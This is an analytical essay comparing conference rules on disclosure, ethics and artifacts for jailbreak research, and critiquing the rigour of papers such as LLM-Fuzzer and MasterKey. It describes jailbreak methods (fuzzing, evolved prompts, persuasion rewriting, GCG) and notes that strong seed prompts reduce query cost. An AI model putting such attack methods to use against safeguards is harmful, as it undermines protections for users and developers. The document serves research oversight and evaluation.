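*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system designed for AI. It defines "flaw" broadly enough to include harmful behaviour as well as security bugs, so researchers can report a jailbreak without first settling whether it is a vulnerability. Under the proposal, researchers would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against people who tested in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone it affects.

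Without a coordinating centre, Yu and colleagues would have had to find a contact at each of the seven organisations, explain the same prompts several times and keep track of the answers. A centre could do this once and could also contact companies that had built products on the open models. A standard report would make results easier to confirm because it would prompt researchers to record the model version and the steps needed to reproduce the result.

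Legal protection matters because looking for jailbreaks usually involves breaking a provider's terms, and a researcher who reports one admits to having done so. No conference can promise that the provider won't close the researcher's account or sue.

The proposal has drawbacks. A centre that received reports from many groups would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which attackers would want to steal. It would also have to decide who counts as affected when thousands of people have modified copies of an open model. Sending all of them the prompts would be close to publication. Because the centre could deliver a report without making the developer act on it, it would improve the first two steps of disclosure much more than the third.

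### China's vulnerability rules

Researchers in China may also have to consider the law. Three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued rules on security vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the ministry within two days. The rules also encourage researchers to report flaws to the ministry, but this deadline does not apply to them.

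The limits on publication matter most to researchers. They may not publish a flaw before the company that makes the product has made a remedy available, unless they assess the need for early publication with the company and notify the authorities. They also may not release tools made specifically to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except that company.

These limits could conflict directly with what a conference asks for. A USENIX reviewer in the United States counts as an individual abroad, and a co-author in Singapore may too. CISA, which USENIX suggests as a coordinator, is a foreign government agency. The artifact rules encourage authors to release attack code, while the Chinese rules restrict exploit tools. For an ordinary flaw in Chinese software, the simplest way to avoid the conflict is to wait until the company has released a fix before submitting the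 paper.

It is uncertain whether these rules apply to jailbreaks. They cover hardware and software but do not mention language models, which few regulators had in mind in 2021. One could argue that a chatbot is software and that a prompt that defeats its safeguards exploits a flaw in it, or that the program is working as built and has only written something its developer dislikes, which makes it a matter for content regulation. The first reading seems more natural when a prompt makes an AI agent leak a user's files, and the second when it makes a chatbot write an insult.

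If the rules did cover jailbreaks, the ban on publishing before a fix would be hard to apply because a developer might never fully fix the problem. Researchers could then wait indefinitely or rely on the exception. Groups that attack only American models would have less reason to worry about whether a Chinese company would cooperate, but the restrictions on people working in China could still apply to them. A cautious author would ask a lawyer before submitting a paper on jailbreaking a Chinese chatbot to a foreign conference.

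### What LLM-Fuzzer and MasterKey report

The 2026 and 2027 rules did not apply to the sampled papers. *Papillon* was published at the 2025 USENIX conference, when the ethics guidelines were still advisory. *JailFuzzer*, if the usual citation is right, fell under the IEEE symposium's recommendation of 45 to 90 days for disclosure. *Don't Listen To Me* and *Do Anything Now* had less to disclose because they mostly studied prompts already online, though developers could still have benefited from learning early which ones worked best.

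The disclosure statements in *LLM-Fuzzer* and *MasterKey* matter more, because both papers produced new jailbreaks for commercial systems.

| | *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu and colleagues) | *MasterKey* (Deng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the authors told | The organisations behind the commercial models they tested, without names | The "respective service providers", without names |
| When | Before the results became public | "Promptly" after finding successful attacks |
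| What the developers answered | Ethics section gives no reply | Ethics statement gives no reply |
| What changed | Ethics section reports no change | Ethics statement reports no change |

The recipients can be inferred. *LLM-Fuzzer* tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and *MasterKey* reports successful attacks on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. As worded, the disclosure statement in *LLM-Fuzzer* does not cover the developers of the open models, such as Meta, even though the fuzzer got Llama 2 to answer 90 of the 100 questions in the first experiment. Yu and colleagues may have contacted Meta anyway.

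It is less clear when Yu and colleagues told the companies. The GPTFuzzer preprint came out on September 19, 2023, 330 days before the USENIX conference opened. If they told the companies before the preprint, the companies had a head start. If they told them only before the conference paper, the method and its first results had already been public for months, and "before our results became public" would be true only of the later results.

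One of the final paper's main targets was gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which OpenAI released in January 2024. The paper also covers Gemini 1.0, which Google announced in December 2023. Yu and colleagues could not have reported results on either model before the preprint. So either they contacted the companies more than once, or they published at least one set of results without the notice that their statement seems to promise. Several rounds of contact would be normal for a project this long, but a single sentence with no dates can't confirm them.

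Deng and colleagues' account has a similar gap. They say in the abstract that they informed service providers, and in the ethics statement that they did so promptly. The NDSS conference began on February 26, 2024, but Yu and colleagues' bibliography lists an earlier preprint version, *Jailbreaker*, from July 2023. Providers had a head start only if they were notified before that preprint, and "promptly" does not establish whether notice came days or months before it, or after it.

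*MasterKey* gives more detail about what was withheld. Deng and colleagues included only examples in the paper and decided not to release their complete set of jailbreaks until the providers had properly addressed the issues. They did publish the 85 existing prompts from their preliminary study on a website, which was sensible because those prompts came from websites and earlier research. The condition for releasing the rest is vaguer. A provider could block the reported prompts in weeks, but if addressing the issues means preventing similar jailbreaks, the set might stay private for good.

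Neither statement would fully satisfy USENIX's 2026 request to say who received the report and what happened next. Two more sentences in each paper would have been enough, even if only to report that a company had acknowledged the message and never written again. A developer's silence is also a useful finding because it would show other researchers that the reporting channel does not work in practice.

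Later test results alone can't show whether a developer acted on a report. Yu and colleagues found that their prompts worked least well on Gemini, and suggest that Google had probably tested it extensively for such attacks. Google might also have used reports from outside researchers, including theirs, or the model might have responded differently to their style of prompt. Separating these explanations would require testing the reported prompts, and similar unreported ones, on versions of the model from before and after the report. If only the reported prompts stopped working, the developer had probably blocked them individually. If both kinds stopped working, the developer might have made a broader repair, though it could have been planning one before the report arrived.

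## How machine-learning and language-processing venues differ

Researchers can also submit a new jailbreak to a machine-learning conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, or to a language-processing conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These venues also have ethics rules, but developed them for papers about models and datasets, most of which involve no attacker. These venues rely mainly on authors' descriptions of their own work. The security conferences do more to check files, and one sets a firm deadline for telling the developer.

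### What authors fill in

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist for authors, based partly on earlier schemes for making experiments repeatable and documenting data and models. The checklist now has 16 questions about topics such as limitations, error bars, computing resources, code and possible misuse. Authors answer yes, no or "n/a" and can explain each answer in a sentence or two.

None of the questions is about who the attacker is. The closest is the one on limitations, where authors are supposed to point out strong assumptions and consider what happens if those assumptions fail. A fuzzer's developers could answer it by explaining that their attack needs thousands of queries from an account that nobody suspends, but they could also answer it by mentioning that they tested only a few datasets.

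Another question is about safeguards for released models with a high risk of misuse. It fits *MasterKey*, which trained a language model to write jailbreaks, better than *LLM-Fuzzer*, whose most sensitive product was a list of prompts. The guidance also mentions datasets collected from the internet, but the risk it describes is unsafe images.

The ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, whose *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist but requires more evidence. Authors who answer "yes" have to give the section of the paper that contains the information, and those who answer "no" have to explain why. The question about risks gives adversarial attacks as an example of a security concern. It suggests precautions such as restricting who can obtain a model and publishing defences along with attacks.

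ACL Rolling Review also asks what instructions and warnings data labelers received, how the researchers recruited them, and whether their pay was adequate. These questions would have been relevant to *LLM-Fuzzer*, whose team found it stressful to read so many toxic answers.

ICML requires papers to include an impact statement, a separate section on the work's ethical aspects and possible effects on society that does not count towards the page limit. If a paper's effects are the familiar ones of machine-learning research, authors can copy a two-sentence statement from ICML that the work may have many consequences but none that need special mention. That statement is reasonable for a proof about optimisation but would be inappropriate for a program that gets chatbots to explain how to make malware. ICML leaves authors to decide whether their paper needs more.

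ICLR asks for the least writing. Every author must read its Code of Ethics and acknowledge it on submission, but the code is a set of principles that ICLR tells readers not to treat as prescriptive. An ethics statement of up to a page is optional, though ICLR recommends one for papers that raise concerns, including potentially harmful methods and security problems. ICLR also strongly encourages a paragraph on reproducibility, which remains optional for 2027.

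### Who reads it and what happens next

If a paper lacks a checklist, NeurIPS rejects it before review. Reviewers, ethics reviewers and area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers) see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. A "no" answer is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harms, which gives authors some reason to answer honestly.

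ACL Rolling Review has a similar policy. Reviewers consider the checklist along with the rest of the submission, and a justified "no" is not grounds for rejection. The venue desk-rejects submissions whose checklists systematically omit both section numbers and justifications, but a submission with a weak discussion of misuse would still reach reviewers.

ICML warns that it will reject without review any paper that breaks its submission policies, which presumably includes papers with no impact statement, but it sets no penalty for a poor statement. ICLR encourages reviewers to raise possible violations of its code, but its guide for authors lists no penalty for omitting the optional statement.

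Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can flag a paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewers only advise, as do the ethics committees at the security conferences, but the NeurIPS and ICML program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS authors can see the ethics reviewers' comments and respond to them.

If a paper submitted to NeurIPS plainly fails to discuss how someone could misuse its method, the reviewer should raise this directly with the area chair instead of sending it to ethics reviewers. The authors may then have to revise the paper, or NeurIPS may reject it and encourage them to submit it elsewhere. A jailbreak paper that doesn't discuss misuse would be an obvious candidate for this process.

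A reviewer might have more trouble fitting a jailbreak paper into the categories in ICML's *Research Ethics*. The example for "Privacy and Security" concerns personal data. "Inappropriate Potential Applications" fits misuse better, and "Legal Compliance" includes terms of use, which researchers usually break when they jailbreak a commercial chatbot. Reviewers could therefore be more likely to consider a breach of contract than whether the developer had time to respond.

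NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate a possible breach of its Code of Ethics at any time, including after publication, to revoke a paper's publication status and to inform the authors' institutions. The penalty is severe in principle, but it depends on somebody reporting the breach.

### The disclosure clause at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is the only one of these four venues with an explicit rule on telling developers about a flaw. Under its code, authors who expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether authors conform to the code, so a "yes" implies that they followed those procedures. The answer need not name a developer or give a date.

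The NeurIPS clause leaves the details of reporting to the company. In 2023, an author who had jailbroken ChatGPT might have complied by filling in OpenAI's feedback form the day before posting a preprint. USENIX's 2026 guidelines were stricter because they tied reporting to the moment of discovery. The NeurIPS clause also gives little guidance on downloaded models whose developers have no procedure for jailbreaks, or on a prompt that works on seven companies' products.

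A company could set terms that suit itself, such as an indefinite ban on publication. The NeurIPS code does not specify what authors should do then. Security researchers have long handled such cases by setting their own publication date, a practice the code neither endorses nor forbids.

ICML adapted its ethics guidelines from the NeurIPS code and refers authors to that code for a fuller discussion, but ICML has no disclosure rule of its own. The ACL Rolling Review checklist mentions adversarial attacks but has no question about disclosing them to developers.

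### The eight venues compared

The table gives the current or most recent rules. The mark in the ethics column refers to the account that authors must supply for review.

| Venue | Threat model | Artifacts | Ethics review | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Absent | Encouraged, though authors must offer some way to reproduce results | Required checklist | Encouraged, following the system owner's procedures |
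| ICML 2026 | Absent | Absent from the call, though experiments must be reproducible | Required impact statement, with stock wording allowed | Absent, apart from a reference to the NeurIPS code |
| ICLR 2026 | Absent | Encouraged | Encouraged statement, required acknowledgement of the code | Absent from the author guide |
| ACL Rolling Review | Absent | Release absent, questions about documentation required | Required checklist | Absent from the checklist |
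| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged for machine-learning papers | Required, with exceptions | Encouraged appendix | Absent from the call, which recommends the 2026 guidelines |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Absent | Required, with exceptions | Required if the paper raises concerns | Encouraged as a way to reduce harm |
| NDSS 2027 | Absent | Encouraged through optional evaluation | Encouraged, with an optional section | Encouraged for high-impact flaws |
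| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Absent | Encouraged through optional evaluation | Required for new attack tools | Required by the end of the rebuttal |

Security conferences and machine-learning and language-processing venues have more similar rules than their reputations suggest. Only one security conference explicitly asks for a threat model, and only for machine-learning papers. NeurIPS, ICML and ACL Rolling Review now require every author to address ethics in writing, while USENIX no longer does. The security conferences are clearly stricter only on artifacts, where two have firm requirements, and on disclosure, where one does.

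"Absent" means only that a venue has no explicit rule. Reviewers at any of these venues can still complain that an attacker is unrealistic, though reviewers at security conferences are probably more likely to do so.

### A checklist answer and a checked artifact

A team that submits a jailbreak fuzzer to NeurIPS and answers "yes" to the question about open code can upload the program in a file of up to 100 megabytes. Reviewers are not required to read this material, and NeurIPS warns those who want to run the code to do so in an isolated environment because nobody has vetted it. A diligent reviewer may notice if an essential file is missing, but no one is assigned to check.

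The team could also answer "no". NeurIPS doesn't allow reviewers to reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new public benchmark. Authors must still give other researchers a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as a detailed description of the algorithm. A description of a fuzzer might be enough to build a similar one but not to obtain the same prompts.

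At USENIX Security, the artifact evaluation committee does that job. Its availability check would catch the missing file if the omission kept readers from obtaining what the authors had promised.

A checked artifact is better evidence that the files exist than a "yes" on a checklist. It is not necessarily better evidence that the attack works, since the compulsory check doesn't involve running the experiments. A team that carefully answers the NeurIPS questions about error bars and computing resources could inform readers better about its results than a team that only archives its code permanently.

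Some of the checklist questions would also be useful at a security conference. ACL Rolling Review asks whether a reported figure is an average, a maximum or the result of a single run. This matters a lot for a fuzzer, which can succeed or fail by luck. NeurIPS asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, including failed attempts. An honest answer could show how much computing went into developing an attack, which the price of one successful search leaves out.

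### An impact statement and an account of vendor contact

An impact statement is mostly about the future. Authors might write, for example, that attackers could misuse their fuzzer but that developers could use it to improve their models. Readers can judge how persuasive these predictions are, but they can't check them when the paper is published.

An account of vendor contact describes a past event. If a team writes that it sent OpenAI 20 prompts on March 3 and received an acknowledgement on March 10, OpenAI can confirm or deny it. The dates also let readers work out how much notice the company had before the preprint appeared. The statements in *LLM-Fuzzer* and *MasterKey* were brief and undated, but they also described a past event.

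A good paper would contain both a disclosure statement and an impact statement, because they cover different matters. Telling OpenAI about a jailbreak does nothing for people whom a jailbroken chatbot insults, and it does not settle whether the researchers should publish the prompts. An impact statement can address both issues, but authors can write a thoughtful one without having contacted anybody.

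ICML points out that a stock statement will be conspicuous if a reviewer later flags the paper. This mildly discourages using one in a paper that presents an attack, but it works only if someone flags the paper.

### Open reviewing and withheld prompts

Machine-learning venues are much more open about peer review than the security conferences. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the discussion with authors, while keeping the reviewers anonymous. Outsiders can see whether a reviewer doubted the judge or asked for tests on another model. The IEEE symposium publishes a short statement on each accepted paper, which gives outsiders less information.

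From 2026, ICML publishes the original submission of each accepted paper, including the supplementary material. If reviewers persuade a team to remove its most effective jailbreak prompts from the final paper, readers could still find them in the original. Authors who want to keep prompts private would have to leave them out at submission, when reviewers might most want to see them.

ICLR goes further by putting rejected and withdrawn papers online too. Authors who withdraw after the deadline cannot delete the paper, and ICLR reveals their names immediately. So a team that learned during review that a developer needed more time could not remove its paper from public view. Code uploaded with the paper also becomes public, but authors can share code privately by posting a link in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can see.

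For its 2026 conference, ICLR set the paper deadline for September 24, 2025 and scheduled public reviews and discussion from November 11. A developer who heard about a jailbreak on the day of submission would have had 48 days before the discussion opened, close to the 53 days' notice that the IEEE symposium's rules allowed in the first round for 2026. The IEEE symposium required authors to give that notice, but ICLR did not.

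### Borrowing between the fields

The NeurIPS rules have influenced those of other machine-learning and language-processing venues, including the ICML guidelines and the ACL checklist. Some security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues proposed a NeurIPS-style checklist for their own field. It would combine standard questions with space for free text, partly so that fewer papers would be rejected on formal grounds.

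The interviews also suggest limits to such borrowing. Hantke and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to rate possible review-form items from one to five. For feedback to authors, free text averaged 4.35 and ready-made categories 3.15. Interviewees thought many ethical problems were specific to a paper and would not fit a list. The sample is too small and selective to represent the field, but the preference makes sense for jailbreaks, which fit awkwardly into ICML's categories.

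Interviewees were fairly positive about publishing a summary of the ethics discussion for each paper, which would bring security conferences closer to open reviewing. Junior researchers rated the idea at 4.10 and senior ones at 3.70. One objection was that publishing the summary might reveal sensitive details, such as that researchers had knowingly committed a minor breach of the law. Jailbreak researchers who have violated a provider's terms might have a similar worry.

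Machine-learning venues have more to learn about disclosure. An interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that disclosure was probably where the security field had the most experience and therefore potentially the most rules. A checklist could easily draw on that experience. The ACL format requires a section number for every "yes", so it would suit a question about whether the authors had told the affected developers, with the date and any reply given in the paper.

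A combined form would still need checking. If security conferences replaced written accounts with checkboxes, authors would save time, but the conferences might lose details such as the company's name and response.

### What the comparison papers did

The four comparison papers appeared in 2024. Two were published at machine-learning conferences. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues), at ICLR, evolves existing jailbreaks into new ones. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues), at NeurIPS, introduced RLbreaker, which uses reinforcement learning to guide the search for jailbreaks. The other two were published at ACL conferences. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues), at ACL's North American conference, NAACL, introduced ReNeLLM, which rewrites a forbidden request and places it inside an ordinary task. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues),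 at ACL's main conference, rephrases requests using human persuasion techniques.

The persuasion paper has the clearest record on disclosure. Zeng and colleagues said they had told Meta and OpenAI about their results before publication. They withheld the model they had trained to rewrite requests and offered details of its training only to researchers they approved. They justified publishing the rest partly by pointing out that people were already using persuasion against chatbots.

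This is more specific than the statements in *LLM-Fuzzer* and *MasterKey*, which named no recipients, even though the ACL checklist does not ask about vendor contact. It also usefully distinguishes explaining a weakness from supplying a tool that exploits it. Like withholding prompts in *LLM-Fuzzer*, the restriction mainly stops people who lack the skill to recreate what is missing.

The code for *AutoDAN*, RLbreaker and ReNeLLM is public on GitHub. In *AutoDAN*'s ethics statement, Liu and colleagues argue that their work will not cause harm in the short term and should lead to better defences. The second claim doesn't establish that defenders will act before attackers do, and neither does *LLM-Fuzzer*'s argument that it helps red teams. It is unclear whether any of the three teams told developers about their attacks.

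Boreiko and colleagues published a more recent example at ICML in 2025, a paper on limiting how unnatural a jailbreak's text can be. It has the most exact threat model of any jailbreak paper discussed so far, although ICML doesn't ask for one. They mainly adapted published attacks to their limit, so they had less of a new flaw to report than researchers who built a fuzzer. It is again unclear whether they contacted a model developer.

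At least one of the five comparison papers, including the ICML paper, reported notifying developers, as did at least two of the seven sampled security papers. Because these counts are minimums and the groups are small, the difference between 20% and 29% is not evidence that notification was less common among the comparison papers.

Even complete records would not settle the matter. Suppose five of the seven security papers and two of the five others had notified developers. If the two fields behaved alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 31% of the time. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but these papers were hand-picked. They differ in ways that affect whether there was anything to disclose, since some attacked commercial chatbots while others concentrated on downloaded models or on jailbreaks already in circulation. Research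 groups also choose where to submit, and a team that routinely contacts vendors might do so whatever the venue's rules.

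## Whether security-venue attacks are tested more rigorously

A venue's rules could also affect how carefully researchers test an attack before publishing it. For a jailbreak search, six checks matter most. Researchers should run the search several times and report how much the results vary. They should compare it with strong existing attacks (baselines) and give every attack the same number of queries. They should validate the judge on answers like those it will score. They should name exact model versions, since a product name such as GPT-4 covers several models. They should also try the attack against defences beyond the model's own training, such as a filter on incoming messages.

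The security conferences' rules on threat models, artifacts, ethics and disclosure don't directly require any of these checks. They could improve testing only indirectly, for instance by letting reviewers inspect the code.

### The criteria applied

The table applies the six criteria to two of the sampled security papers and to *FuzzLLM* (2023), a preprint about a program that combines known types of jailbreak into new prompts.

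| Criterion | *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu and colleagues) | *MasterKey* (Deng and colleagues) | *FuzzLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Five runs of each experiment, with standard deviations | Ten tries of each question and prompt in the preliminary study | Averages over three random selections of prompts |
| Fair baselines | Rival attacks only in the transfer test | Four models doing the same rewriting task | Its own version of *MasterKey*'s rewriting method |
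| Validated judge | 96.16% agreement with human labels, on ChatGPT's answers | Preliminary results reviewed by hand | About 4% errors, on Vicuna-13B's answers |
| Equal query budgets | Equal tries on the final target for most attacks, unequal search beforehand | Ten rewrites per prompt from each model | 300 prompts per type of jailbreak for every target |
| Fixed model versions | Exact for the main targets, looser for some others | Chatbots that their operators could update | A date for the GPT models, names and sizes for the rest |
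| Tests against defences | No added defence | Live services, probably with filters | No added defence |

All three addressed randomness, but they measured different things. Deng and colleagues repeated individual prompts, which shows how reliably each prompt works, while Yu and colleagues repeated the whole search, which shows how much another team's result could differ from theirs. Repeating the whole search is more useful for judging a fuzzer, because one lucky rewording early on can affect the rest of the search.

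*LLM-Fuzzer* is weakest on testing against defences. The abstracts of all four comparison papers (*AutoDAN*, RLbreaker, ReNeLLM and the persuasion paper) report that existing defences had trouble stopping their attacks. *Papillon*'s abstract makes a similar claim, so not all security papers neglect this test. Boreiko and colleagues' ICML paper goes further by adapting its attacks to the filter and measuring the computation each one used. That machine-learning paper is more careful than *LLM-Fuzzer* about both budgets and defences.

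### LLM-Fuzzer's experiments

Yu and colleagues drew the questions for their first two experiments from two public datasets. They kept only the 100 questions on which all 77 handwritten jailbreaks had failed against both gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, so those jailbreaks scored zero by design.

The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of the results over five runs. In the first experiment, the program searched for a separate prompt for each question, and in the second it searched for prompts that worked on many questions.

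| Measure | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 100 | 96.85 ± 1.85 | 90.00 ± 1.41 |
| Queries per question | 225 ± 39 | 345 ± 46 |
| Tokens per successful prompt | 64,010 ± 7,910 | 82,730 ± 10,230 |
| Estimated cost per question | $0.048 | $0.062 |
| Questions answered with the best single prompt | 89.20% ± 0.74 | 57.82% ± 2.99 |
| Questions answered with any of the best five | 93.14% ± 1.47 | 85.02% ± 3.57 |

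The runs agree closely, so luck in one search can't explain the high success rates. However, 96.85 can't be the average number of questions answered in five runs, because the average of five whole numbers can end only in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. It may be a typing error, or the researchers may have averaged a different number of runs. Either way, the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

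The choice of questions leaves a larger gap. If the target's answers varied, one of the 77 original prompts might have worked on another try, even for a question on which all of them had failed. The natural control would be to repeat the original prompts with the same limit of 500 queries per question, which allows about six more tries of each. The paper reports no such control, so it is unclear how many successes came from new wording and how many from retrying. Retrying would probably have achieved little if the researchers had turned off random word choice in the targets.

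The second experiment scores prompts on the same 100 questions that the program used to find them. Each run had 50,000 queries, enough to test about 500 prompts on all 100 questions, and the best of 500 will usually score somewhat higher on those questions than on new ones. In the third experiment, which used new questions and added twelve models, the best single prompt still got answers to more than 40% of the questions on eight models.

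The third experiment is also the only one that compares *LLM-Fuzzer* with outside attacks. One, GCG, uses a model's internal signals to compute text that weakens its refusals. Another adds a stock phrase to the question, and the last is a version of *MasterKey*'s rewriting method. *LLM-Fuzzer* beat all three by a wide margin.

But the comparison was only partly fair. The researchers generally let each attack try one prompt per question, then five. Before that, *LLM-Fuzzer* had used 150,000 queries to choose its prompts, while the *MasterKey* baseline only reworded five popular jailbreaks. The comparison is still useful to someone who wants the strongest prompts, however many queries it takes to find them. It doesn't show which method finds good prompts more efficiently, because a rival might also have improved with 150,000 queries.

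In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced parts of their program and repeated the second experiment on Llama 2. When the program chose at random which prompt to vary next, its best prompt got Llama 2 to answer 34% of the questions, down from 58% with the original program. That difference is too large to be noise, so feedback from the judge helped the search.

The evidence for some other parts is weaker. The program rewords prompts in five ways, and removing any one of them lowered the best prompt's score by 2.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Yu and colleagues take the consistent drop as support for keeping all five, but they give no standard deviations for the reduced versions. If those versions' scores varied as much between runs as the full program's, two five-run averages would typically differ by about 1.9 points by chance, so the smallest drops could be noise.

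### How a small judging error can grow

All these results depend on the trained judge. On its validation set, it labeled 2.71% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed about 6% of the harmful ones. GPT-4, the most accurate alternative the researchers tried, labeled 8.24% of the harmless answers as harmful and took nearly an hour and a half to do what the trained judge did in 37 seconds.

The published error rates imply that about 35% of the validation answers were harmful. At that proportion, the judge would have been wrong about roughly 5% of the answers it accepted. In a search for a difficult jailbreak, however, almost every answer is a failure, and the judge has hundreds of chances to accept one wrongly.

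Suppose a search stops at the first answer the judge accepts, and each failed answer has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge. The chance of at least one mistake in 225 failures is

1 − 0.99²²⁵ ≈ 0.90.

So the search would have had about a 90% chance of stopping at a false success before getting through all 225 failures, in which case the researchers would have counted the question as answered.

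The 1% rate is only an illustration and is probably too high for this judge. It would have ended the average search within 100 queries, but searches against GPT-3.5 took 225. The 2.71% rate from the validation set would have ended the average search within 37. Many failed answers in a search are presumably flat refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the judge probably makes most of its mistakes on borderline answers.

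Even a very low error rate in the judge could matter, though. One run on GPT-3.5 used about 22,500 queries and produced about 97 accepted answers. If the judge had wrongly accepted 0.43% of failed answers, those errors alone would account for all 97.

The successes were probably not all false. In the second experiment, a single prompt produced answers that the judge accepted for 89% of the questions. Scattered mistakes couldn't produce a rate that high, but a systematic mistake could. In the preprint, Yu and colleagues describe answers in which the model plays the role a jailbreak assigns to it but still withholds the forbidden content, and they labelled these as failures. If a new prompt produced a convincing version of this behaviour that the judge had not seen in training, the judge might repeatedly accept it.

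Reading the accepted answers would settle much of the doubt. The first experiment produced about 930 of them over five runs on both targets. One person could check them all in about a day and a half, working as fast as the team did when it labelled its training data. Yu and colleagues report no such check in the conference paper. In the preprint, they say they found some misclassified answers, usually ones people also found hard to judge, but they don't say how many.

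*FuzzLLM* reports a more direct check, in which its researchers reviewed the judge's labels for 2,100 answers from their attack and found that 4.08% of the labels were wrong. However, all the answers came from Vicuna-13B, a downloadable model that also served as the judge. On GPT-4, the attack's overall success rate was only 13.47%. If the judge made errors at the same rate there, and every error counted a failed attack as a success, nearly a third of the reported successes would be wrong.

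The same preprint gives an example of a systematic judging error. When the researchers cut Vicuna's answers off after 64 tokens, the measured success rate was about 82%, compared with about 75% for longer answers. Vicuna often repeated the harmful question before answering it, and the judge marked the repeated question as a violation. The shorter limit therefore raised the measured success rate without helping an attacker.

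### From preprint to conference paper

The GPTFuzzer preprint of 2023 offers a rare view of how a paper changed on its way to a security conference.

| | Preprint, 2023 | USENIX Security paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the first experiment | 46 that resisted the handwritten prompts on Llama 2 | 100 that resisted them on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 |
| Targets in that experiment | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 |
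| Result on Llama 2, using all 77 prompts | 43 of 46, with 178 queries on average | 90 of 100, with 345 queries on average |
| Repetition | Single figures | Average and standard deviation of five runs |
| Cost of the search | Queries | Queries, tokens and dollars |
| Queries for the transfer search | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| New models in the transfer test | 9 | 12 |
| Baselines in the transfer test | Included handwritten prompts | Three rival attacks, without handwritten prompts |

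The harder questions are probably the most valuable change. In the preprint, the handwritten prompts together got ChatGPT to answer all 100 questions, and the best single prompt worked on 99. A fuzzer could hardly improve on that, so a high success rate against ChatGPT was little evidence that the search helped. The success rate became better evidence once the researchers chose questions on which the handwritten prompts failed.

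The five runs are another clear improvement. They make the evidence for the Llama 2 result much stronger, though the result looks slightly worse in the final paper, with a success rate of 90% instead of 93% and nearly twice as many queries.

The final paper also dropped some useful comparisons. In the preprint's transfer test, handwritten prompts were the second-best method against commercial models, ahead of GCG. Without that comparison, readers of the final paper can't see how much the fuzzer improves on prompts already available for those models.

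The preprint also compared starting prompts. With the five strongest handwritten jailbreaks, the program succeeded on all 46 questions and needed about 22 queries for each. With only the prompts that had failed on every question, it succeeded on 21 and needed 359. The conference paper lists starting prompts among the factors it will study but reports results only for other parts of the program. An attacker with a good collection of old jailbreaks might therefore need far fewer queries than the paper reports in its headline figures, at least on similar models.

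The judge's accuracy and error rates are identical in the two versions, so the team probably kept the same judge. If so, a judge trained on ChatGPT's answers from 2023 scored a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The two models may write refusals differently, and a fresh set of labelled answers would have shown whether this affected the judge.

The preprint already states that the researchers told the companies behind the large commercial models about the results before they became public. If so, those companies had some notice of the first results before the preprint appeared.

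Peer review may have prompted some of the improvements. Yu and colleagues thank the anonymous reviewers for their suggestions but don't say what those suggestions were. The conference paper includes results for Gemma, a Google model released in late February 2024, after that year's last submission deadline, so the researchers probably added at least those tests during or after review.

But the researchers also had their own reasons to revise the paper. OpenAI had replaced the model they first attacked, other teams had published competing methods, and people were using the public code. They could have added repeated runs for any of these reasons, and reviewers at a machine-learning conference might have asked for them too. USENIX does not publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell which changes its reviewers requested.

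### Problems across many papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture of what is normal at security conferences than a single case can. It examines 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at the four security conferences and four software-engineering conferences, looking for nine common problems in research that uses or tests language models. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the hardest cases.

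They found at least one problem in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems that were present or likely. The most common was a failure to identify the model precisely, which affected 53 papers throughout and another nine in part. None of those papers acknowledged it. Thirty-four papers extended findings from some models to others without enough testing. Unchecked labels from language models were less common. They affected, or probably affected, at least part of 15 papers, nine of which discussed the risk.

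By these standards, *LLM-Fuzzer* reports model versions better than most papers do, because it gives the full identifier of its main commercial target. It also tests many models before making broad claims. Evertz and colleagues don't assign problems to named papers, so their study can't be used to score the sampled papers individually.

To show why exact versions matter, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them not to reveal it. They made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each version, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 16.11% of the time on the newer gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which Yu and colleagues attacked. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would hide this more than threefold difference.

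A program can score this test unusually reliably by checking whether the key appears in the answer. But the test doesn't measure how readily a model answers harmful questions, so the difference may not hold for ordinary jailbreaks.

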